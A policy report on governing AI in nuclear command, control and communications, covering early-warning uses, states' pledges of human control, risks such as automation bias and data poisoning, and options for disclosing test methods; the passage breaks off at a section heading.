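# Policy options for governing AI in nuclear weapons: transparency, standards and research investment

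## Where AI enters nuclear forces and what could go wrong

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers and links that warns a government of attack, informs its leaders' decision on nuclear use and carries their order to the forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons and some form of NC3. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five of them as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the other four (India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan) are outside the treaty. Automation has been part of NC3 for decades, but machine learning is newer. Machine-learning software derives its rules from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. It can sort satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports faster than human analysts can, and it has matured while the United States is modernizing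 its NC3.

Governments therefore have to decide how widely to use this software, and what to promise, disclose or forbid to one another. These decisions depend largely on where in the network the software is used, since an error in a maintenance schedule and an error in a missile warning have very different consequences.

### From a sensor to an order

When a missile leaves its silo, its engine burns hot enough for infrared satellites to detect the plume within a minute or so. Ground radars detect the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Computers then work out where it came from and where it is heading. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that early-warning systems do this with rule-based software and pass the result to human operators for validation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's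 *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, from late 2025, state that U.S. Space Command runs the satellites, the radars and the Missile Warning Center, while U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces, is responsible for the integrity of the warning system as a whole.

If the operators find the warning credible, senior officers take it to the head of state. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. Advisers set out the options, the president decides, and a coded order travels over several separate radio and satellite links to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

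All of this may have to happen while an incoming missile is in flight. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine off the coast may take half that or less. Detection and assessment take up the first few minutes, and the order has to go out early enough for the targeted US missiles to leave their silos before the warheads arrive. Analysts usually estimate that this leaves a US president ten minutes or less to decide.

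The deadline comes from a posture called launch on warning, in which a state would fire on evidence of incoming missiles, before they land. A state that trusts its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack (its second-strike capability) can wait. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired US Air Force general, says that launch on warning can compress the decision to "mere minutes", while in other crises leaders may have days or weeks.

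Neighbouring states can have even less time to assess an attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025. One strike targeted the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

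### Uses of AI along the chain

AI has gone furthest in early warning. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, uses a tool called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner write that before Pathfinder, the data stayed in separate systems and NORAD had no complete view of it. In 2024, the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

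A more ambitious project began in September 2026. The *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) is a call for bids from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. It is for software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one running account of space and missile threats. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It must also attach a confidence score to its findings and show where the data came from. Its alerts must support three kinds of workflow: analyst in the loop, where nothing happens until a person approves; human on the loop, where the machine acts unless a person stops it; and automated. The call covers missile threats in general, but a nuclear warning would begin with the same kinds of sensor.

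Decision-support software is meant to sort information, forecast outcomes or propose options for the people who decide. In its 2025 posture statement to Congress, STRATCOM said it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Targeting uses include guidance, target selection and planning flight paths around missile defences. In maintenance, machine learning predicts when communications and other equipment will fail so that crews can repair it in time. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that work on AI to defend NC3 networks against cyberattacks was continuing, although nuclear uses were generally "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

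The type of software matters as much as where it is used. A rule-based program is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why. Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have historically preferred such systems for this reason. Deep learning, which passes data through many layers of a neural network, is much better at recognizing complex patterns such as an acoustic or infrared signature, but it is far harder to reconstruct how it reached a given answer.

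AI can also affect nuclear decisions without anyone installing it in NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, by Shanahan's count, and many other systems feed into them, including conventional sensors, intelligence tools and networks. If an analyst uses a language model to summarize reports, the summaries may shape an assessment that later reaches a nuclear planner, who may not know that a model was involved.

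### What the nine states have disclosed

The public evidence is thin and mostly concerns the United States, and even there experts disagree about the basic facts. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into NC3. That is hard to reconcile with STRATCOM's statement the same year that it was looking for ways to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML stands for machine learning). Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as AI, since Mishra and Reiner include decades-old rule-based warning software and Shanahan seems not to. It is fairly clear, though, that STRATCOM is moving toward integrating AI. At its annual symposium in August 2026, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, Admiral Correll, by then its commander, listed AI integration among the tasks under way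 alongside NC3 modernization.

Russia inherited Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a Soviet system for passing on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership. Public information does not show how much modern AI Russia has added to Perimeter or to its warning network. In TASS's *AI to ensure military superiority for army* in February 2026, Colonel General Vasily Trushin, a deputy chief of the General Staff, called AI "an operator's assistant, not a decision maker", but he was speaking of the armed forces as a whole. A month later, the daily Kommersant reported in *МИД* (the Russian initials of the foreign ministry) that Russia had told the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that people keep control of its nuclear weapons. This statement of policy does not identify which systems contain AI.

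China is building a layered warning network of satellites and several kinds of radar, and outside researchers think joint theatre command posts collect and analyse the data. Su and colleagues found no direct evidence linking AI to this effort, but they cite Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, who said China can react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. If that is right, China has the same reason as the United States to want faster processing.

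Britain and France have mainly offered principles and warnings. For example, the British defence ministry expressed concern about "machine-speed escalation" in 2022, and a French ethics committee has called for clear chains of responsibility wherever the armed forces use AI. India's official documents largely avoid the subject, although the BrahMos missiles it used in May 2025 had AI-based guidance and target recognition. Pakistan has endorsed human control without describing its own systems. Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Israel or North Korea.

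States that disclose less may still use as much AI as the others. In *Nukes and AI*, a March 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, described the integration of AI into each country's military as a well-kept secret. States also define NC3 differently. In China the term refers mostly to software for command systems, while the US definition covers the whole infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces.

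### How AI could contribute to nuclear war

Strategic stability is the usual measure of these dangers. Su and colleagues define it as having no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) and no incentive to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). AI could weaken stability by causing mistakes. It could also weaken it while working perfectly, if a rival concludes that its own weapons are no longer safe from attack.

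The best-known mistake predates modern AI. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when Oko, a partly automated satellite warning system, reported a US intercontinental missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had produced the signal. Petrov did not know that, but he reported a false alarm because ground radar showed nothing, he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. According to *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, the Soviet leadership would have had grounds to launch if Petrov had judged otherwise.

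Su and colleagues take the incident as a warning about immature and poorly tested systems. It also shows that the human check relied on three things that a person who merely confirms what is on the screen does not supply: a second source of evidence, some idea of how a war would begin, and Petrov's willingness to disbelieve the computer.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, is a concern throughout the debate. Shanahan expects it to be worst under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, all conditions that a nuclear alert would create. Su and colleagues describe a slower process, in which operators come to mistake the machine's suggestions for their own conclusions. A good record may make the problem worse, since an officer who has seen a system be right for years has less reason to doubt it when it is wrong. Experiments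 on how people and language models behave in simulated crises give some indication of the danger, though none can reproduce a real crisis.

A warning system can also fail by missing a real attack. A detector tuned to catch every faint signal is less likely to miss an attack, but it will also raise more false alarms. A government that fears a stealthy, precise nuclear or conventional strike on its forces may accept that trade-off. It may also automate more of its response, so that a late warning still leaves time to act. Su and colleagues identify this fear as one reason for faster and wider automation.

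Speed is itself a hazard. Software that delivers an assessment two minutes earlier gives a leader two more minutes to think, but only if the decision isn't also brought forward. A leader who expects the enemy to use similar software and act at machine speed has a reason to decide sooner. Su and colleagues observe that having only seconds, as Pakistan did in May 2025, is a strong incentive to hand more of the assessment to machines.

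Nuclear crises have been few, and no state has ever had to recognize a real missile attack with nuclear weapons, so a model would have very little data from which to learn what such an attack looks like or how leaders should respond. An adversary could also corrupt the training data (data poisoning) or feed false signals to a finished system, and users may not notice if the model's reasoning is opaque. Shanahan adds that an error in one model can spread through others that use its output without verification. Erin Dumbacher, in a *Foreign Affairs* article summarized by Dnes.bg, also describes how a deepfake, a convincing fabricated video or recording, could persuade the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy was about to strike.

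The remaining dangers could arise without any mistake. Nuclear weapons on submarines at sea and on mobile launchers on land are the most likely to survive an attack because an enemy cannot find them. AI that combined enough sensor data to track them reliably would put a state's ability to retaliate in doubt, and that state might feel pressure to use its weapons in a crisis before it lost them. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have written that China and Russia increasingly worry about US technology for tracking mobile launchers. Similar worries exist in the United States, where a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory, argued that the country should consider road-mobile missiles because AI, new sensors and autonomous vehicles might expose its submarines.

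Nobody has shown publicly that such tracking works, least of all under water. The prospect of it can still undermine stability, because a government that must plan its forces decades ahead cannot wait for proof, and the responses open to it (more silos, more mobile missiles, a launch-on-warning posture) are themselves destabilizing. The Livermore proposal is an example of arms race pressure that arises from a forecast.

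Conventional weapons that use AI already threaten nuclear forces. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers, using AI to help recognize targets and navigate through jamming. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to aggression by a non-nuclear state, such as Ukraine, that has a nuclear-armed backer. An attack on a radar can also leave the state that owns it less able to detect incoming weapons and to tell a limited conventional raid from the start of a nuclear strike. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, an investigative essay from June 2026, argues from contracts and commanders' statements that the United States is moving AI into "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a launch and disable the weapon beforehand. The essay is written to argue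 a case, and contracts are weak evidence of what a system can do. Still, predicting a launch is much less certain than detecting one, and acting on a prediction could start the war it was meant to prevent.

### How AI could lower the risk

Some of the same technology could make nuclear war less likely. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how machine learning could discard false missile tracks before they reach an operator, compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. The last check is valuable because many past false alarms came from technical failures. Such software might well have marked the signals of 1983 as doubtful. Shanahan's longer list of possible benefits includes safer warheads and better verification of arms control.

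Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the US State Department, said on ChinaTalk that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI belongs throughout the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network, above all in early warning, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.

The case for using AI is strongest in detection. States test missiles regularly, so engineers have real launches on which to train and check a model. They have no comparable data for judging whether a launch is an attack and what its purpose is, which is the question a leader faces. Agahi similarly argues that a system may be good at spotting launches and still lack the political and military context needed to determine whether one is a genuine threat. As a warning, Agahi cites the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse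 intelligence and find targets much faster than before. A strike on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of what can happen when armed forces do not adequately verify the intelligence behind an AI-generated assessment.

Better detection also helps only if leaders keep the extra time it gives them to decide. Shanahan's overall judgment is that the risks to stability probably outweigh the benefits when AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces the human role in them. That judgment does not apply to a tool that tells an operator a sensor is broken. The harder problem is that software for fusing sensor data has more than one use. A program that helps one state recognize an incoming missile may, with other inputs, help it find a rival's mobile launchers, and the rival cannot easily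 tell which use the program is being put to.

Proposals for managing these risks fall into three groups. Transparency measures cover what states tell one another, from pledges of human control and disclosures about their systems to hotlines and notices of incidents. Rules and standards limit what states may do with AI, through bans on particular uses, technical requirements and tests, and national laws and contracts. Research investment funds work that the other two depend on, including studies of how people use machine advice under pressure and how one state could check another's claims without learning its secrets.

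## Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

A pledge of human control is the least demanding commitment a nuclear-armed state can make about AI. The government declares that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it does not have to disclose any systems or admit inspectors. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since made roughly similar statements. These differ in how much of the process from sensor detection to launch order they cover, and therefore in whether they rule out anything armed forces might want to do.

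### What each state has promised

In a paper submitted to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in August 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This covers the decision, the information behind it and the delivery of the order. Other governments have copied this wording more than that of any other pledge. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, reproduces it along with most of the other pledges.

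Two months later, the US Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, covered the same actions but set a different requirement for them. The United States would keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" that the president makes to start or end nuclear use. The Trump administration restated the policy in May 2026 but promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", leaving out the words "all actions critical to". Read literally, the 2022 version requires a person at every critical action, while one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the 2026 version. The change may be only editorial, and the Arms Control Association treats the new text as a reaffirmation.

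In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain also promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any AI in its strategic systems. The pledge establishes who has the authority to use the weapons, but hardly covers the staff work that supports such a decision.

The joint US-Chinese statement is much narrower. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but did not mention warning, advice or the transmission of orders. The statement matters mainly because two rivals made the promise together. In a white paper a year later, China added that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control, with people bearing ultimate responsibility. The paper did not define "relevant", and it is unclear whether "weapons systems" includes warning satellites.

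The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as resolution 80/23, is the most ambitious text. Member states adopted it on 1 December 2025, demanding "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons as a whole, including any that use AI. They also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that affirm this control, put it into practice and state that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Governments should voluntarily report on their measures to relevant forums, as far as national security allows. The preamble quotes the US-Chinese and the French-British wording and calls for similar declarations from others. It also covers risks other than autonomous launch, listing distorted information and shorter response times as possible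 causes of accidental or unauthorized use.

Despite the word "demands", a General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind states. The appeal to publish doctrines is also ambiguous. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, "nuclear-weapon State" means only the five recognized powers, and on that reading the appeal does not cover India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. The demand for control and oversight is not limited in this way.

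Russia was late to address the subject. In December 2024 the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his service had not yet fully studied the AI tools it was introducing even for routine work. That reason for keeping people in charge could cease to apply once the tools are better understood. As of October 2025, Su and colleagues still listed Russia among the states without a clear official stance. In its national report to the 2026 review conference, Russia went further, saying it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation), with strict oversight by the highest military and political leadership. This assurance is difficult to apply to Perimeter, which is meant to work after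 the leadership is dead, unless switching it on beforehand counts as oversight.

India made its pledge in February 2026, when Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". India has long said publicly that only a political council can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that an executive council advises it. Misri's pledge would not rule out software that shaped the executive council's advice. Pakistan has endorsed the principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to do the same. It also signed up to the Blueprint for Action, which came out of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea and repeats the wording France, Britain and the United States used in 2022.

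The remaining nuclear-armed states are Israel and North Korea. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily issue a statement about how it controls them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces gives the country's leader the power to decide on their use, but also provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" may well refer to standing orders that officers would carry out, not to a machine. North Korea has not clarified the human role, although no other nuclear-armed state has published a rule that so plainly needs such a clarification.

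### The Trump-Xi talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, but the talks produced less in writing than the headlines suggested. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. Neither The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) nor AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported any pledge of human control in the fact sheet. Xi said at the White House that the two countries should keep the development of AI "always under human control", but he was speaking about AI in general.

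They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

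In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention nuclear weapons or include a reply from Trump on this point. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. In Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Bessent also described the discussion of nuclear arsenals as separate from AI.

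The November understanding is therefore known mainly from a television interview with Treasury Secretary Bessent, and neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions, but it requires less, since a person can be "involved" in a launch without controlling it. For nuclear weapons, the 2024 statement is still the firmer commitment because it is in writing and mentions them explicitly.

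### Loop, judgment and control

The vocabulary of these pledges comes largely from the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. States have held that debate at the United Nations since 2014, and the terms mean different things in it than they do in the nuclear pledges.

Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorize specific targets. A human on the loop can only step in to stop the machine. The difference is greatest when time is short. If an overloaded warning officer does nothing, an alert goes forward if the officer is on the loop but not if the officer is in it. In either arrangement, the officer may understand the alert very well or hardly at all.

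For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise well before a weapon reaches its target. Defenders of this standard argue that "in the loop" wrongly suggests a person guiding the weapon from launch to impact. Su and colleagues call this standard less strict than the US standard for nuclear weapons. The two standards could conflict in a system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. For example, the Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 call for software to track missile threats includes an automated workflow. Automation might be acceptable for defending an air base, but the stricter nuclear pledge should apply if the software's alert also reached a nuclear commander.

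Meaningful human control is the most demanding of these ideas and has no agreed definition. A 2024 UN report gives some idea of what it involves by listing what states think the people in charge of an autonomous weapon need. They should know enough about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law, and be able to exercise judgment. They should also be able to limit its tasks, its targets and the duration, area and scale of its use, and to change its mission or switch it off. Part of this list does not apply to nuclear forces, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Control has to come before launch and would consist mostly of good information, some time to think and the power to refuse.

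Russia objects to writing such terms into international agreements. In comments to the UN on military AI, it called human control an important constraint but opposed references to "meaningful human control" or to the form and degree of human involvement, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. It has a point about the definitions, but a state that accepts human control in principle and rejects any terms describing its extent keeps nearly all its freedom of action.

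### Three test cases

Suppose AI drafts three strike plans, the only options a president sees, and the president chooses one and gives the order. A person has made the decision, which satisfies the US-Chinese statement of 2024. But the software may have left out alternatives, such as waiting for data from a second sensor or calling the enemy's leader, and the president has no way of knowing. Drafting options is surely critical to informing a decision, so if nobody reviews the list or can rewrite it, the arrangement violates both the joint paper of 2022 and the US posture review.

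A hurried officer's approval of the list would meet the posture review's pledge, at least formally, because a human would be in the loop. The joint paper's pledge is harder to meet because it covers control as well as involvement, and an officer with no time to think of alternatives has little control.

In another case, AI labels a radar track as an attack and the label goes up the chain of command. The US-Chinese statement does not cover this step either. The 2022 pledges do if the label counts as a critical action, but their wording leaves that unclear. Computers have turned radar echoes into trajectories for decades without anyone approving each calculation. The pledges can't sensibly forbid that, so they must apply to a later step, presumably the judgment that the tracks amount to an attack. The governments that made the pledges have not identified that step.

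Having an officer on the loop, who could cancel the label but need not confirm it, would fail the US test. It might well satisfy the General Assembly, which asked for control and oversight of the system, not approval of each step. It is less clear whether the label would conflict with the resolution's other phrase, on systems that autonomously initiate decisions, because the alert does not make a decision but starts the countdown to one.

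Finally, suppose that the president has given an order, officers have confirmed that it is genuine, and AI relays it, choosing among satellite and radio links and resending the message when one fails. The more reasonable reading of the 2022 pledges is that they allow this as long as the software cannot create, change or withhold an order and a crew still has to act on it. Congress had something like this in mind when it wrote of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Read very literally, the pledges could require a person to approve each transmission, because relaying is critical to executing the decision, but that would make the network slower and easier to disrupt for no obvious gain. The pledges would forbid software from authenticating the order itself or firing the missile.

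The table shows how the main texts apply to the three cases, on the assumption that nobody checks the machine's output in the first two and that crews carry out the order in the third.

| Text | AI drafts the only options | AI labels a track as an attack | AI relays an authenticated order |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, August 2022 | Broken | Broken | Broken only on a literal reading |
| US posture review, October 2022 | Broken | Broken | Broken only on a literal reading |
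| US and China, November 2024 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Broken | Broken | Kept if people supervise the network |
| Russia's national report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Kept |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | Kept | Kept | Kept |

### How a pledge could reduce the risk

The claim that a pledge makes nuclear war less likely depends on several premises, and some are stronger than others.

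A pledge of human control assumes that a government might otherwise hand a nuclear task to a machine. This is doubtful for the decision to use nuclear weapons, because leaders do not usually give away their most important power, and no nuclear-armed state has publicly proposed to let software decide. The main reason a state might do so is fear of a strike that kills its leadership, which led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. The assumption is easy to accept for warning and advice, because armed forces have good reasons to automate both and have begun to do so. A pledge about the decision alone therefore rules out something few governments want. A pledge that covered how the decision is informed would affect systems they are already buying.

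The argument also holds only if a person at that step makes a mistaken launch less likely. Petrov's conduct in 1983 supports this, but he doubted the system and had a second source of evidence. An officer with neither might do little more than add delay.

A pledge also has to change what the state builds. It could do so by giving officers, lawyers and legislators a rule to cite when a contractor offers to automate a step. The US pledge has lasted reasonably well, passing from a Democratic administration's posture review into an act of Congress and then into a Republican administration's report. Its survival is consistent with the pledge constraining policy, but equally consistent with the armed forces having always meant to keep people in charge.

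The last premise, and the least secure part of the argument, is that rivals believe the pledge enough not to automate in reply. A credible pledge would weaken the pressure to match an enemy's machine speed. But a state that keeps a person in its own warning centre lowers its own risk of error whether or not anyone abroad believes the pledge.

### Objections and replies

Many critics accept the pledges but doubt that they do much. A person who approves a machine's account of events may have very little control over those events. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He expects that commanders under pressure will receive menus of options from an algorithm, have too little time to think of alternatives, and tend to trust the machine. Experiments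 have measured that tendency, with mixed results.

In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, helping it interpret vast streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech Kimball gave that July, quotes the remark. Two months after the commander spoke, the United States renewed its promise to keep a human in the loop. The difficulty is that a state can keep this pledge while relying more and more on software to describe the world to the people who decide.

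Defenders can reply that this is an argument for better pledges. A government could promise that officers will see evidence the model did not produce, that someone other than the model will draft at least one option, or that no alert will go forward on the basis of one system alone. Su and colleagues cite analysts who consider the present commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" unless accompanied by benchmarks and a system of governance. If those analysts are right, the remedy is to supply the benchmarks. The reply is sound in principle, but the Arms Control Association's fact sheet, last reviewed in July 2026, found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

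A second complaint is that nobody can verify a pledge. Inspectors can count missiles, but a person's role in the chain of command depends on software settings and procedures, which a state can change quickly and will not show to a rival. A government that secretly automated its warning system would have a strong incentive to keep promising human control.

There are two partial answers to this. The first is that most leaders want to keep the decision for themselves, so they have little reason to break a promise to do so. They have much more reason to break the promise about informing decisions, because cheating would save time. The second is that a country's own legislature, auditor or inspector general, given security clearance, can compare a system with the published policy if the policy is specific enough. Publishing doctrines, as the General Assembly has called for, would help with this,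 at least in countries where such bodies have some independence, but it would do little to help an American judge a Chinese or Russian promise.

Some governments without nuclear weapons have a more basic objection to the pledge. They worry that an emphasis on human control might legitimize human decisions to use nuclear weapons. Condemning a launch because a machine ordered it could make a launch ordered by a president seem acceptable, although it would kill the same number of people. This objection has already kept the pledge out of one international text. In 2023 the United States sought backing for its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles. An early version contained the sentence on human control over nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear-armed states questioned the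 sentence, explaining their objection in closed meetings, and that the United States left it out of the updated version it offered to other states.

The usual reply is that safety measures do not imply approval. Few opponents of nuclear weapons would want to remove the locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without the right code, even though these locks, like the pledges, presuppose that the weapons exist. This answers the charge of logical inconsistency but not the political worry that nuclear-armed states will present an easy promise as evidence of responsible behaviour and use it to put off disarmament.

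Careful drafting can meet some of that worry. In resolution 80/23, each of the three paragraphs on human control includes the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and the preamble adds that measures to reduce nuclear risk are no substitute for disarmament. This wording makes human control an interim demand by states that still want nuclear weapons eliminated. Even without such wording, South Korea and other states without nuclear weapons endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action, which included the 2022 sentence, so the objection does not rule out agreement. For a government that still objects, the resolution's wording is probably the better model, although a nuclear-armed state that intends to keep its arsenal will find it harder to sign.

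## Openness about military AI and its costs

When a government pledges human control of nuclear weapons, rivals learn who makes the decision but very little about the software that informs it. The government could also disclose information about its policy, systems or tests. Such a disclosure is a transparency measure if its purpose is to reassure others. However, much of the information that would reassure a rival about a warning system would also help the rival attack or fool it.

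Transparency is weaker than verification, which means using methods a rival can trust to check that a state is keeping an agreement. If Britain publishes an account of how it tests its software, Russia has to take Britain's word for it unless Russian engineers can verify it by running the tests themselves. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is any voluntary step that lowers the chance of war by misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Some disclosures are CBMs, but so are hotlines, which need not reveal anything about either side's systems.

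Voluntary measures appeal to governments that cannot agree on treaties. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from the University of Maryland research centre CISSM, notes that many advocates of binding arms control turned to voluntary measures in the 1990s because they seemed a faster way to reduce nuclear threats. Treaties have since become scarcer, and New START, the last one limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

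### Five levels of disclosure

A state could publish its policy on AI, name the functions in which it uses AI, describe its testing methods, release its test results, or let outsiders examine the system, with each step revealing more than the last. A hypothetical early-warning classifier shows what a rival would gain at each step. The classifier reads infrared data from satellites and estimates the probability that each hot spot is a missile launch. If the probability exceeds a set threshold, the classifier alerts an officer, who compares the alert with radar data before passing it on.

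At the level of policy, a state could announce that no alert will reach its leaders until an officer has confirmed it with a second sensor. Rivals would then know that a software fault should not be enough to start a war. The announcement would give an attacker little useful information, although an enemy planning a first strike would learn that blinding the radars might delay the response.

A state can go further by disclosing the classifier's function, explaining that it detects launches and does not select targets, propose strikes or search for mobile launchers. This addresses the rival's worst suspicions, since similar software could do all of these things. But the rival's hackers also learn which program is worth breaking into, and its engineers learn that disguising a missile's plume might be worth the money.

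The state could then describe its tests. Engineers might replay recordings of real launches, add false signals like those that have caused trouble before (sunlight on clouds, forest fires, civilian rockets), feed the classifier deliberately altered data, and repeat everything after each update. A rival could check whether the tests cover the events it worries about, such as its own upcoming launch of a new satellite rocket. But it could also look for gaps, and if the list includes no test with decoys, it might try using them. Publishing the general method and keeping the test data secret would limit this danger, much as cryptographers publish their algorithms and protect only the keys.

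Test results are riskier to release. Suppose the satellites pick up 1,000 harmless hot spots a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000. It would then raise a false alert about every ten days, and a rival could see how much depends on the officer. If the state also reported that the classifier misses 2 per cent of launches in clear weather and 20 per cent under thick cloud, an attacker would know to strike under thick cloud. Releasing only the false-alarm rate doesn't fully solve the problem, because false alarms trade off against missed launches, and a rival could estimate one rate from the other.

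Access to the classifier would reassure a rival most, because the rival's own experts could test it on data of their choosing, but they could also learn to deceive it. Anyone who can query a neural network often enough can look for small changes to the input that reverse its answer, and the search is much easier with a copy of the model. An attacker could use such changes to hide a real launch, and a third party that wanted two other states to fight could use them to fake one. The experts also could not be sure that the version they tested was the one in service. Giving access to a domestic regulator instead avoids most of these dangers, but then the rival has to trust the regulator.

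Of the five, testing methods probably offer the best balance between informing other states and protecting secrets. They show something of a system's quality, which a policy statement does not, and reveal much less than test results. They may also be easier to discuss. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in 2026 that the standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them more easily than to classified programmes.

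### What states have published

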